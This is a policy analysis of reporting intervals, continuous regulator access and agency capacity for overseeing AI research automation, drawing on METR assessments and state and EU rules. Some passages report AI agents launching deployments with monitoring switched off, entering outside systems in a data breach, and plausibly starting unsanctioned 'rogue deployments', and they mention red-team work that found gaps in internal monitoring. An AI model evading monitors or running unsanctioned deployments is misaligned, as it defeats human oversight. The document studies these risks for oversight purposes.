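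Hugging Face made the breach public before OpenAI named the cause, so a rule should also cover events that outsiders notice first. The European Code already commits companies to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give outsiders a direct channel for reporting incidents. A rule could set the deadline to run from when a credible report arrives through that channel, even if the company has not finished checking it.

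Late notification is common outside AI companies too. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of Services Australia, which had reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the national privacy regulator 50 or more days after becoming aware of them.

### Short notices and later corrections

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it waited to tell the agencies about the Medicare breach after discovering it because it wanted to complete its investigation and give them a detailed account. The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A rule with a single deadline can encourage the same behaviour, because a company that expects to report only once has a reason to wait until its investigation is complete.

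There is a good case for waiting, because early reports tend to be thin and are often wrong. OpenAI published its full technical report on Hugging Face on 26 August, 36 days after first naming its models. If it had tried in July to list every outside system its agents had entered, the list would have been wrong, because the company had not yet found the Medicare breach. A mistaken report can also lead officials to investigate the wrong model, or lead an organisation to stop checking its systems because the report doesn't list it among those affected.

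Staged reporting avoids much of this conflict by setting several deadlines, each for information that the company can reasonably have by then. Under the European Code, the initial report covers the dates, the harm, the known chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company notes what information is missing and can leave the root cause analysis for later. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and files a final report within 60 days after that.

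If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have owed a first report by 20 August and an update by 17 September. Its email of 10 September would have arrived a week before the update was due. The final deadline is the schedule's weak point. An incident counts as resolved only once the company has adopted corrective measures, so a slow repair can delay the final report indefinitely. The four-weekly updates are important for this reason.

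The EU's AI Act allows an incomplete first report, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains. During an investigation, a company must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in ways that could affect later study of the causes. Sending a brief first report therefore lets engineers start making those changes sooner.

California and New York require an incident report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. Fifteen days is a long time to prepare such a short report. Both states allow the company to amend its report when it learns more, but neither requires it to, so an early mistake could stay on file. A better rule would set a shorter first deadline and require companies to correct important errors.

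Companies will send early notices more readily if an honest mistake carries little legal risk. New York and California both exempt reasonable good-faith statements from their bans on misleading ones, and both keep incident reports out of public-records requests. Failing to report is riskier than sending an honest early report, because a company that fails to report an incident in New York can face the same penalties as one that makes a false statement. In California, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review.

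The protection for corrections could still be clearer. A company's lawyers might worry that an amended report would help prove the original was misleading. A rule could provide that a prompt correction is not evidence of a false statement unless the company already had the correct information when it filed the original.

### A staged deadline for research automation

Staged reporting works well for a new internal model because the deadlines can be counted from its first day of use, so nobody has to decide when the company discovered a change in the pace of research. The table applies one possible schedule to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which entered internal use on 24 February 2026.

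| Stage | Deadline | Contents | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 72 hours | The model, the start date and the research teams using it | 27 February |
| Interim report | 14 days | Early test results and computing power used by its agents | 10 March |
| Full report | 60 days | Measured effects on research and the updated risk analysis | 25 April |

Officials would have had the first two documents before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. The company could have written the notice without waiting for an estimate of how much faster research had become, because the notice would not have included one.

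In the earlier example of a model that arrives the day after a quarterly report, the total delay was 64 days even with an extra filing. Cutting the filing deadline from four business days to 72 hours would shorten that delay by at most three days. Counting the deadline from when the model enters use would save the 14 days the company took to notice the model's effect.

Gradual changes have no such start date, so their deadline could be counted from the day the company's records first show that a measure has passed its threshold. The rule would also have to set how often the company compiles the figures. A company that compiled them once a quarter could meet a 72-hour deadline every time and still report a change three months late.

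## Replacing filings with continuous access

When research moves too fast for any workable reporting interval, an agency can use continuous access instead. An automatic feed of a few measures is fast but includes only figures chosen in advance, while people on site can ask about things nobody thought to measure.

### Feeds, examiners and evaluators

A live feed suits numbers that a company's computers already record, such as the computing power AI agents use, the number of agents running, and the time people take to review flagged activity. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. They also report that OpenAI's research organisation went from 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August to 5.7 in November, a rise of 84%. A daily feed would show whether the rise was steady or came in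 a single week.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies disclose such measures, including how much computing power agents can use on experiments without a person's approval, but they don't go as far as proposing a live feed.

Most of the proposals rely on people. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could go beyond reporting rules and place accredited private auditors or government evaluators inside certain AI companies to audit or supervise their research. They model this on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors and on the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines American national banks. An auditor checks what a company has done against a standard, while a supervisor follows the work as it happens and can press for changes. On supervision, they cite Peter Wills's 2025 paper *Regulatory supervision of frontier AI developers*.

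ARI wants a standing government team to examine each developer's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. The team's work would supplement ARI's quarterly and four-day filings rather than replace them. ARI calls the examination continuous, but it would mainly be scheduled reviews, with extra ones after an incident or a whistleblower's complaint. ARI doubts that the government could continuously examine every developer on every risk as their number grows.

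In June 2026 OpenAI proposed periodic independent assessments and the sharing of measurements. Periodic assessments happen at intervals, just as reports do. Suppose an assessment began every six months, took 11 weeks like METR's study of Anthropic, and described the company as it was at the start. Officials' newest information could then be 37 weeks old, compared with 21 weeks under quarterly reporting.

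Anthropic has gone furthest in putting continuous access into practice. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. SecureBio and Accenture are also working as evaluators. METR will publish its results, but under a voluntary arrangement an agency may learn of them only when the public does. A rule could give embedded evaluators the right to report their findings to officials before publishing them.

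### How much delay access removes

In the earlier example, a model arrived the day after a quarterly report and the government took 134 days to respond. The table shows the same case under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Noticing | Waiting and preparation | Reading | Deciding | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports only | 14 | 76 | 14 | 30 | 134 |
| Extra filing within four business days | 14 | 6 | 14 | 30 | 64 |
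| Live feed | 14 | 0 | 14 | 30 | 58 |
| Notice within 72 hours of a new model's first use | 0 | 3 | 14 | 30 | 47 |
| Examiner who learns of the model on its first day | 0 | 0 | 14 | 30 | 44 |

An on-site examiner saves only three days compared with a 72-hour notice, and a live feed is slower than the notice because someone has to spot the change in the data. The 14 days for the feed may be optimistic, because officials would see only the start of a shift in the trend, without company staff's knowledge of what they changed and when.

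Access is much more useful when a trigger fails. If the company decides that the new model isn't a material change and files nothing extra, the total goes back to 134 days. An examiner who attends the company's meetings would still know about the model. Access is therefore mainly a safeguard against a company that misjudges or ignores its duty to report.

On-site examiners could also help officials decide faster. ARI would require examiners to immediately report any imminent risk of severe harm that neither the federal standards nor the company's framework addresses, and their findings could support an emergency order. Officials would then have some of the evidence a court wants before they issued the order.

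### What METR's assessments show about timing

The 14 days for reading is the least certain figure in the table. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* suggests that reading can take much longer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR private information about monitoring and the pace of progress, and access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust.

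The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published the report on 19 May. By then the newest evidence was 64 days old and the oldest was 92 days old, about a quarter. METR expected the finding to go out of date quickly because it thought such deployments would become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

Some of those 64 days went into agreeing on what to publish. METR wrote a private report for each company, had the companies approve which private details it could disclose, and sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date. An agency with a legal right to the information could skip these steps when briefing its own officials.

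METR published its later study of Anthropic much faster, on 5 November, a week after the work ended. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, working from 12 August to 29 October. That is about 27 person-weeks, and nearly all of that work took place after METR had access.

Narrower questions take less time to answer. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did similar work at OpenAI, also in three weeks. Evaluators can test directly whether an agent could evade a monitor, but they have no comparable test for how much AI has sped up research.

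If officials needed 78 days to interpret a live feed, as METR did with Anthropic's data, the total delay in the example would rise from 58 days to 122. That would still be faster than a quarterly report, which would take 198 days in total if it needed the same study. But an agency that expected to understand a change within two weeks could need much longer. A permanent team would probably work faster than METR did, because it would already know the staff and the records.

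Reviewing a finished document can also be slow. METR (2026) published a review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May, at least 69 days after the report. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk.

The clearest benefit of METR's access was that it revealed doubts Anthropic had left out of its public August report, which put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public version would have reassured an official waiting for the figure to reach two, even though the private one would have alarmed them. A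 filing rule could reveal some of these doubts by requiring companies to report the central estimate and its range.

METR learned when models became available to most Anthropic employees, which let it place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. With those models included, a lasting acceleration looked more plausible than a one-time jump. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. A feed that gave officials just those dates and each model's test scores would be simple and quite useful.

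### Redactions and missing checks

Anthropic extensively redacted METR's study, including, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose that the company had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but removed nothing from it. METR had deeper access for its study, so it saw more that the company wanted to keep private.

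Redactions matter less if an agency receives the full findings in confidence. Missing checks are a bigger problem because they leave everyone in government without an answer. Pistillo and colleagues note that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety dropped out of the study's scope midway. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models. In the earlier four-company pilot, any participant could have withdrawn partway through without public notice. A government that relies on access for timely information needs a legal right to the data that a company can't withdraw during an examination.

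### False alarms and missed changes

Daily data produce many chances for a false alarm. Suppose an agency watches three measures at each of five companies, and each measure has a 1% chance of leaving its normal range on an ordinary day. The agency would get about 55 false alarms a year. If research sped up twice in that year, only about one alarm in 28 would be genuine. Officials could ignore any change that lasted less than a week, but they would then respond to genuine alarms a week later.

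Some false alarms would last for days. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A project that size at Anthropic would have raised its August agent count by a third for nearly four days. It could have looked like a jump in research automation, even though the agents were doing mathematics. An on-site examiner could have found this out by asking one question, which is a good reason to combine data feeds with on-site examiners.

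A feed can also miss real changes. Anthropic's published monitoring figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI monitors most but not all of its deployments. OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off. Activity left out in these ways would not appear in a feed of review times, but it would still use computing power, so data centre records are a useful check.

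An agency could test how quickly its staff notice a change. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws in AI work to see whether a company's reviewers catch them. They compare this with airport security, where the authorities project images of fake weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds. Similarly, a company and a senior official could secretly agree to insert an artificial jump into the agency's feed and time how long the agency takes to ask about it.

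Officials may notice a change promptly and still disagree about what it means. METR's team was not unanimous after 11 weeks, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. An agency should therefore decide in advance which readings will lead to which steps, so that it doesn't start debating what a reading means only after an alarming one arrives.

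### Security and trade secrets

A feed from several companies would be a tempting target for attackers, because it would show which company was ahead and how fast it was moving. Even a careful evaluator can have trouble protecting its systems. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to METR's accounts for public AI models in March and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near misses.

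Companies also worry about competitors. Anthropic said its redactions targeted confidential information that could speed up other developers. ARI would keep filings confidential, exempt trade secrets from public-records requests, and require security that matches the data's sensitivity. The same protections could cover a feed.

An agency could also collect less data, so that a thief would gain less by stealing it. The feed might carry only the percentage change in each measure since the previous week, while the detailed records stayed at the company for examiners to inspect. Officials would find it harder to compare companies, and a visit to see the records might take a day or two. That is still faster than any deadline the state laws set for reporting incidents that aren't an immediate danger to life.

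### Examiners who grow close to the company

METR acknowledges that its need for good working relations with developers affected the four-company pilot. It says it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR took no payment for the later study of Anthropic, though the company let METR use its models for free. Anthropic agrees that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

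Examiners who grow close to the company can bring back the delay that continuous access was supposed to remove. They might give the company another few weeks to explain a strange figure before telling the agency. A fixed deadline for passing on specified findings, perhaps 24 hours, would limit this delay.

ARI would rotate examination teams and restrict job moves between examiners and the companies they examine. Each new examiner would need time to understand the company. If that took 11 weeks of a two-year posting, it would use about a tenth of the examiner's time. Replacing half the team at a time would ensure that someone there already knew the company.

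### Measures that lose their meaning

A feed can keep running after its figures stop being informative. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. If the company eliminated that waiting, the same number of agents could do up to five times as much work, but a feed that counted running sessions would show no change. Measuring computing power has a similar weakness, since a more efficient model can do more research on the same chips.

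Company-wide averages can also hide the most important cases. AI might lead a modest share of a company's work overall but every task in one line of research. Pistillo and colleagues would have companies flag such lines separately.

People on site are more likely to notice when a measure has stopped working, but the agency also needs a regular occasion to replace it, which the quarterly report could provide. The company would list any change in how it counts agents or computing power and give the previous quarter's figures under both the old and new definitions. Officials could then tell whether a jump in the feed came from faster research or from a different way of counting.

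## What frequent reporting costs the company

Every way of giving officials newer information takes up staff time at the company. Reporting twice as often takes less than twice the work, because the company does much of the work only once, before the first report.

### Set-up work and the work of each report

A company that has never measured research automation has a lot to build before it can report. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and lists the work that remains for each. Most of that work is set-up, such as writing software that sorts computing jobs by purpose or agreeing on what counts as a high-stakes research decision. The company's lawyers also have to work out what the rule requires, and its security staff have to arrange a safe way to send the reports.

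Each report then brings its own work. Someone extracts the figures and explains any that moved, a lawyer reads the draft, and an executive signs it. If S is the year's share of the set-up work, n the number of reports a year and c the hours each one takes, then

hours per year = S + n × c

Only the second part grows with frequency.

A company can also do more set-up work to reduce the time each report takes. Suppose automating a set of figures takes 500 hours and saves 100 hours per report. The company recovers those hours after five reports, which takes five months with monthly reporting, 15 months with quarterly reporting or five years with annual reporting. A company that reports once a year may sensibly keep compiling the figures by hand, so the hours it spends on each report are a poor guide to how many a monthly report would take.

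Governments can make the set-up easier by publishing guidance early, as the SEC did before its rule on cyberattacks. Companies absorbed that rule "with ease", according to the Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025).

### Matching the interval to the measure

Some of the 14 measures take much more work to repeat than others. Chan, Padarath and colleagues judge how feasible each one is but don't propose reporting intervals, so the intervals in the table are inferences from how a company would collect each figure.

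| Measure | Feasibility, in the paper's judgement | Suitable interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computing's share of research spending | High | Monthly |
| How computing power is divided among activities | Moderate to high | Monthly |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Monthly for numbers, yearly for performance |
| What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Monthly |
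| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Monthly, once tracking software exists |
| Computing power needed to reach a given test score | Moderate to high | Quarterly |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | Recorded at each decision, totalled quarterly |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Low to moderate | Recorded at each incident, totalled quarterly |
| Scores on tests of AI research skill | High | At each major model update |
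| Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | At each major model update |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Every six months |
| Defects in work that AI produced | Low to moderate | Every six months |
| Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | Low to moderate | Yearly |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Yearly |

The monthly measures mostly come from records a company already keeps, including personnel files and accounts. Permission lists take some effort to compile the first time but little to update.

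Staff surveys are easy to run, but people tire of answering them. The answers also drift as staff get used to better tools and expect more before they call something a boost. A monthly survey would probably get fewer and less careful replies, so it could be less accurate than one run twice a year.

Controlled trials take much longer. The company has to recruit skilled people, give each team the same rules for working with AI, and run matching tasks for every group. The participants also differ between rounds, which makes trends hard to interpret. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that once a company has results from human experts on a set of tasks, it can compare a new AI model's results with theirs at very little extra cost. The company could therefore repeat the human part of the trial once a year and test AI models as they arrive.

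Defect rates also need time, because some errors are found long after the work is finished. A figure for the latest month would leave those errors out and be too low.

The measures that are easiest to report monthly are not always the most informative. The number of researchers could stay level or even rise until automation is nearly complete, because people become more valuable while AI still needs their help. Computing's share of spending can rise just because chips cost more. Written permissions may differ from what staff allow in practice. The slower measures are a useful check on the monthly ones, even though their information is older.

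### What happened when listed companies changed their interval

The best evidence on reporting frequency comes from company accounts, because several countries have changed how often listed companies must report. The United States may do so next. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposal, published in May, would let a company file one six-monthly report instead of three quarterly ones, in addition to its annual report.

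Many investors dislike the idea. Cohn (2026), in *Investors oppose semiannual reporting, says poll*, reported that most of those surveyed preferred quarterly reports. Professional bodies including the CFA Institute warned of wider information gaps and higher costs, according to Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*. A campaign page, Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), puts opposition at 99% of more than 200,000 public comments. The SEC still listed the change as a proposal at the end of July. In mid-October it was still finalising the rules on its 2026 agenda, as Ouseph (2026) reported in *SEC Reporting Changes Are Coming. Is Your Infrastructure Ready?*

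The SEC estimates that a quarterly report takes 135 hours of staff time and $27,027 in outside fees, or about $110,000 in total. It expects a six-monthly report to cost only 20% more, although it covers twice as long. A company that switched would save about $198,000 a year, or 60% of what it now spends on quarterly reports. Companies in a 2019 Nasdaq survey reported more staff time, with a median of 300 hours a quarter, a mean of 853 and one answer of 20,000.

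Some companies would save less than that because lenders often require quarterly or even monthly accounts regardless of the law. An AI developer would be in a similar position if one state lengthened its reporting interval and another did not.

Evidence from Israel suggests that reporting less often brings modest savings. Keren Bar-Hava (2021) found that when small listed companies moved to six-monthly reports, their outside auditors' hours fell by about 20% and their audit fees by 16%.

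The wider effects are less clear. Britain made quarterly reports compulsory in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. A 2017 CFA study found that the requirement had no significant effect on how much companies invested, but that more analysts followed them after it began. Companies that later returned to six-monthly reports and published no voluntary updates in between lost some of that coverage.

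Peter Kajüter and colleagues (2019) studied companies in Singapore near the size threshold for compulsory quarterly reporting. They found that compulsory quarterly reports lowered the value of smaller companies without clearly giving investors better information, but found no sign that the reports made managers' investment decisions more short-sighted.

The American studies use data from about 1950 to 1973, when companies were moving from annual to six-monthly and then quarterly reports. Renhui Fu and colleagues (2012) found that more frequent reports narrowed the information gap between investors and made it cheaper for companies to raise money. Arthur Kraft and colleagues (2018) found that companies invested much less after they began reporting more often, apparently because managers paid more attention to short-term results.

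Most of these effects wouldn't carry over to AI reports. Frequent accounts can make managers short-sighted because share prices react to them, but a confidential filing to an agency would not move the share price. The British reports were also thin, and many gave no sales or earnings figures. The American data are more than 50 years old. Company earnings also rarely double in a few months, as some AI measures do.

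Two findings are more useful. Robert Stoumbos (2023) found that the information gap between investors grows steadily after each results announcement and falls at the next one, much as an AI report becomes more out of date until the next one. Tobias Bornemann and colleagues (2025) studied Austrian companies after Austria relaxed its quarterly reporting rule. Few stopped reporting quarterly, but most left out the detailed notes, which suggests they mostly preferred shorter reports to fewer reports. A short monthly table would likewise let AI developers report often by keeping each report brief.

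### Estimating the hours for one developer

The SEC's figures are a reasonable starting point for estimating how many hours an AI report would take. If doubling the reporting period adds 20% to the work, each report takes about 108 hours, plus nine hours for every month it covers. The SEC assumed the 20% rather than measuring it, and applying it to monthly and annual reports is a further assumption.

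The low estimate below uses those hours. The high estimate multiplies everything by 6.3, the ratio between Nasdaq's mean of 853 hours and the SEC's 135. The other inputs are assumptions:

- The company files four extra reports a year, and each takes 40 hours.
- Staff spend two hours a week checking whether a trigger has occurred.
- A monthly table of logged figures takes ten hours, and the company needs eight a year because the quarterly reports include the other four.

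Past company filings give some basis for the number of extra reports. The Social Science Research Council counted 9 to 14 event filings about AI from each of Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company over almost three years, or roughly three to five a year.

| Schedule | Low estimate, hours a year | High estimate, hours a year | Full-time staff, at 1,800 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
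| Annual | 220 | 1,400 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| Quarterly | 540 | 3,400 | 0.3 to 1.9 |
| Monthly | 1,400 | 8,900 | 0.8 to 4.9 |
| Annual plus triggers | 480 | 3,000 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| Quarterly plus triggers | 800 | 5,100 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
| Quarterly plus triggers and monthly tables | 880 | 5,600 | 0.5 to 3.1 |

Full monthly reporting takes about 2.6 times as many hours a year as quarterly reporting. The ratio falls once set-up work is included. If that work took 3,000 hours and remained usable for three years, the low estimates would rise to about 1,540 hours a year for quarterly reports and 2,400 for monthly ones, so three times as many reports would take about 1.6 times as much work.

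The monthly tables add only 80 hours to the low estimate, so they take by far the least staff time of any way to give officials newer figures. Triggers take staff time even when they lead to no filings, because staff have to keep checking whether one has been met.

The low estimate is more plausible for reports of logged figures than for full risk analyses. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, or 1,080 hours. Four studies of that depth would take more than 4,300 hours a year, which exceeds even the high estimate for quarterly reports.

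Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Full monthly reports would cost $1.1 million to $7.2 million a year, assuming the SEC's hourly rate and proportional outside fees. That is 0.2% to 1.4% of $500 million, the revenue above which SB 53 applies.

Time would be a bigger problem. Larger listed companies have 40 days after a quarter ends to file their report. A developer that needed 40 days for each monthly report would have to start each one before finishing the last.

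### Safety staff, duplicate filings and leaks

A developer could object that who spends the hours on reporting matters more than the total. Safety researchers are often best able to explain a change in research automation, and every report takes them away from other work. The high estimate for monthly reports, nearly five full-time staff, would be almost a tenth of a 50-person safety team. Listed companies have made a similar complaint about quarterly accounts. The US Chamber of Commerce told the SEC in 2019 that the accounts take up time senior managers and directors could spend on other things.

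This is a good argument against a full risk analysis every month, but a weak one against monthly figures. Accountants and data centre staff can supply most of those, and software can do much of the collecting. Charnock and colleagues add that reporting scores on the benchmarks they suggest should not be too burdensome, because developers already publish those scores when they release a model.

The small number of covered developers also limits the total reporting time. If five companies filed full monthly reports, they would spend about 44,000 hours a year in total, even by the high estimate. By comparison, the SEC attributes 2.6 million hours a year to quarterly company reports.

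That doesn't help an individual developer, and the burden would be heaviest for a small one because some of the work is the same at any size. The SEC considered letting only smaller companies report every six months. An AI agency could similarly allow a longer interval for a developer whose models are well behind the leaders', and shorten it if the developer caught up.

Duplication is a more serious complaint. By 2028, a developer covered by the laws in California, New York and Illinois would have to submit 12 quarterly summaries a year, four to each state. It might also send the EU updated reports on its most capable models, and the FRONTIER Act could add four federal summaries. Writing the 12 state summaries separately would take about 1,600 hours on the low estimate, while 12 monthly reports to a single agency would take 1,400. If all three states accepted the same report, the company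 could send it every month and do slightly less work than it would writing separate quarterly summaries.

The saving would be smaller in practice, since the three laws are so similar that a company would reuse most of the text. But different forms and cut-off dates would still create work without giving officials new information. Charnock and colleagues designed their list of disclosures to serve the reports due under SB 53, New York's act and the European Code, and that list could be a basis for a shared format.

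American regulators sometimes accept filings made to other agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission excuses certain licensees from another filing if they submit the SEC's quarterly form, and New Hampshire accepts the form from some finance companies in place of the financial statements it otherwise requires. A shared AI report would have to follow the shortest interval that any participating agency requires. Otherwise a company could delay the report for every agency by using California's option to choose its own schedule.

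More frequent reports also increase the risk of leaks. Monthly reports to three states would put 36 documents a year into government systems, compared with 12 under quarterly reporting. Each report would also reveal more about timing. The SEC notes that six-monthly totals can hide details that competitors could learn from quarterly figures. Similarly, a monthly figure for computing power might reveal the start of a large training run that a yearly average would hide.

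Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors could learn of a new training run long before the model's release, and that news of a company moving computing power towards internal research could push its rivals to do the same. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate staff surveys as low in sensitivity but the division of computing power as highly sensitive. That division is one of the easiest figures to report every month, but leaking it would be among the most damaging.

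Keeping the monthly detail but limiting who receives it makes more sense than averaging the figures over a longer period. Averaging would protect the company, but it would hide the sudden changes that officials most need to see. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving information about a model's origins to regulators and auditors first, then publishing it after a short delay. One secure system shared by all the agencies would cut the 36 documents back to 12, though a thief who broke into it would get everything at once.

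## Whether the agency can read and act in time

Faster filings help only if someone at the agency reads them and has the power to respond. Most of the bodies that receive reports on internal AI use, or would receive them under the bills in Congress, have few staff for the job, and several could not order a company to stop anything.

### Staff, money and legal power

California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. SB 53, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the office to run one channel for incident reports and a confidential one for summaries of the risks from internal use. The office must review the incident reports that developers send, but the statute doesn't require it to review the summaries, so officials could legally leave a summary unread for months.

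Evidence about the office's speed is indirect and not encouraging. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* lists gaps at the office's cyber centre, including in scaling up incident response and intelligence analysis to meet even typical demand. LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, quoted a state legislator's complaint that the review of the 2018 Camp Fire came out about seven years late, ten months after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 began. The comparison is loose because a disaster review takes far more work than a first reading of a quarterly summary.

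The main federal body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. NIST's page on CAISSI describes its work as making voluntary agreements with developers, running evaluations and helping with standards. The evaluations focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Research automation is not among the examples, and the page lists no power to demand reports or block a model.

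ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the Commerce Department hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research.

The centre's officials now report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior staff there, after what a White House official called coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move might shorten the decision delay by putting people who understand the evidence closer to those who decide. But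 the centre describes its teams as small, and it would have three fewer senior staff to read reports.

The European Commission's AI Office has more people and more formal power. By 2025 it had over 125 staff, though many work on matters other than safety. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the market. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers concern models on the European market, so the Commission could do little about a model used only for research inside an American company.

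### What $84 million would buy

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that the federal centre would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. IFP has recommended a staff of 184.

IFP multiplies a salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, for about $351,000 a person, or $64.7 million for 184 people. Adding 10% for overhead, and then 18% of the new total for outside contracts and computing, brings the sum to $83.9 million, or about $456,000 per employee. At that rate, $10 million pays for about 22 people, and the $27 million that the administration requested for 2027 would pay for about 59.

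Few of the centre's staff would read company reports, because the Action Plan also has the centre build tests, study Chinese models and represent the United States in standards bodies. The item in IFP's budget closest to reading filings is $13.7 million, or about 39 people, for monitoring AI progress and running evaluations. IFP calls $84 million a minimum and expects that managing a response to research automation would take substantially more. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million for set-up.

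The FRONTIER Act would send federal reports to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that one line in the definitions creates the position. The bill authorises no budget and no special hiring powers. An earlier draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years. The new office would have 180 days to write its main rules while also recruiting its staff.

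The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations of this kind on developers. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), that clause is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed the bill without adding funding, the federal office could become the main recipient of these reports before it had the staff to read them.

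That is not about to happen. As of September 2026, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), and the Senate had no timetable for its own AI bills (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

### How a backlog forms

An agency can have enough staff for the average month and still be slow. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for how long a filing spends at the agency, from its arrival until someone finishes reading it:

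average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of filings staff can finish in a month, and arrivals are the number that come in. The formula assumes that filings arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to read. The results below are for an agency that can finish ten filings a month.

| Arrivals per month | Average time at the agency | Average number of unfinished filings |
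|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 1 |
| 8 | Half a month | 4 |
| 9 | 1 month | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 19 |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 8 filings a month to 9.5 adds less than a fifth to the work but quadruples the delay. At 8 filings a month, staff have nothing to read a fifth of the time, which lets them absorb a busy week. A budget office might well see that spare time as waste and cut it.

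If ten developers report quarterly, the agency receives 40 filings a year, or about 3.3 a month. The formula gives an average of four and a half days. That is too low, because quarterly filings don't arrive at random. If all ten arrive on the same day, staff will finish the last one a month later, and the average will be about 17 days.

Weekly reports from the same developers would add up to 520 filings a year, of which the agency could finish 120. At the end of the first year, it would have 400 unread filings and would need more than three years to reach one that arrived that day.

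More staff could solve this. If each filing takes one analyst half a month, handling ten filings a month requires five analysts. Keeping the average delay for weekly reports to half a month would require capacity for about 45 filings a month, or 23 analysts. At IFP's cost per employee, they would cost about $10.5 million a year, slightly more than CAISI's whole budget.

But a weekly filing could be much shorter than a quarterly one. If each weekly filing were a one-page table that took an hour to read, reading all 520 would take less than a third of one analyst's year. Doing a study as deep as METR's study of Anthropic for each of the 40 quarterly filings, however, would take about 24 people. The reading time per filing matters at least as much as the number of filings, so an agency should settle the format before the interval.

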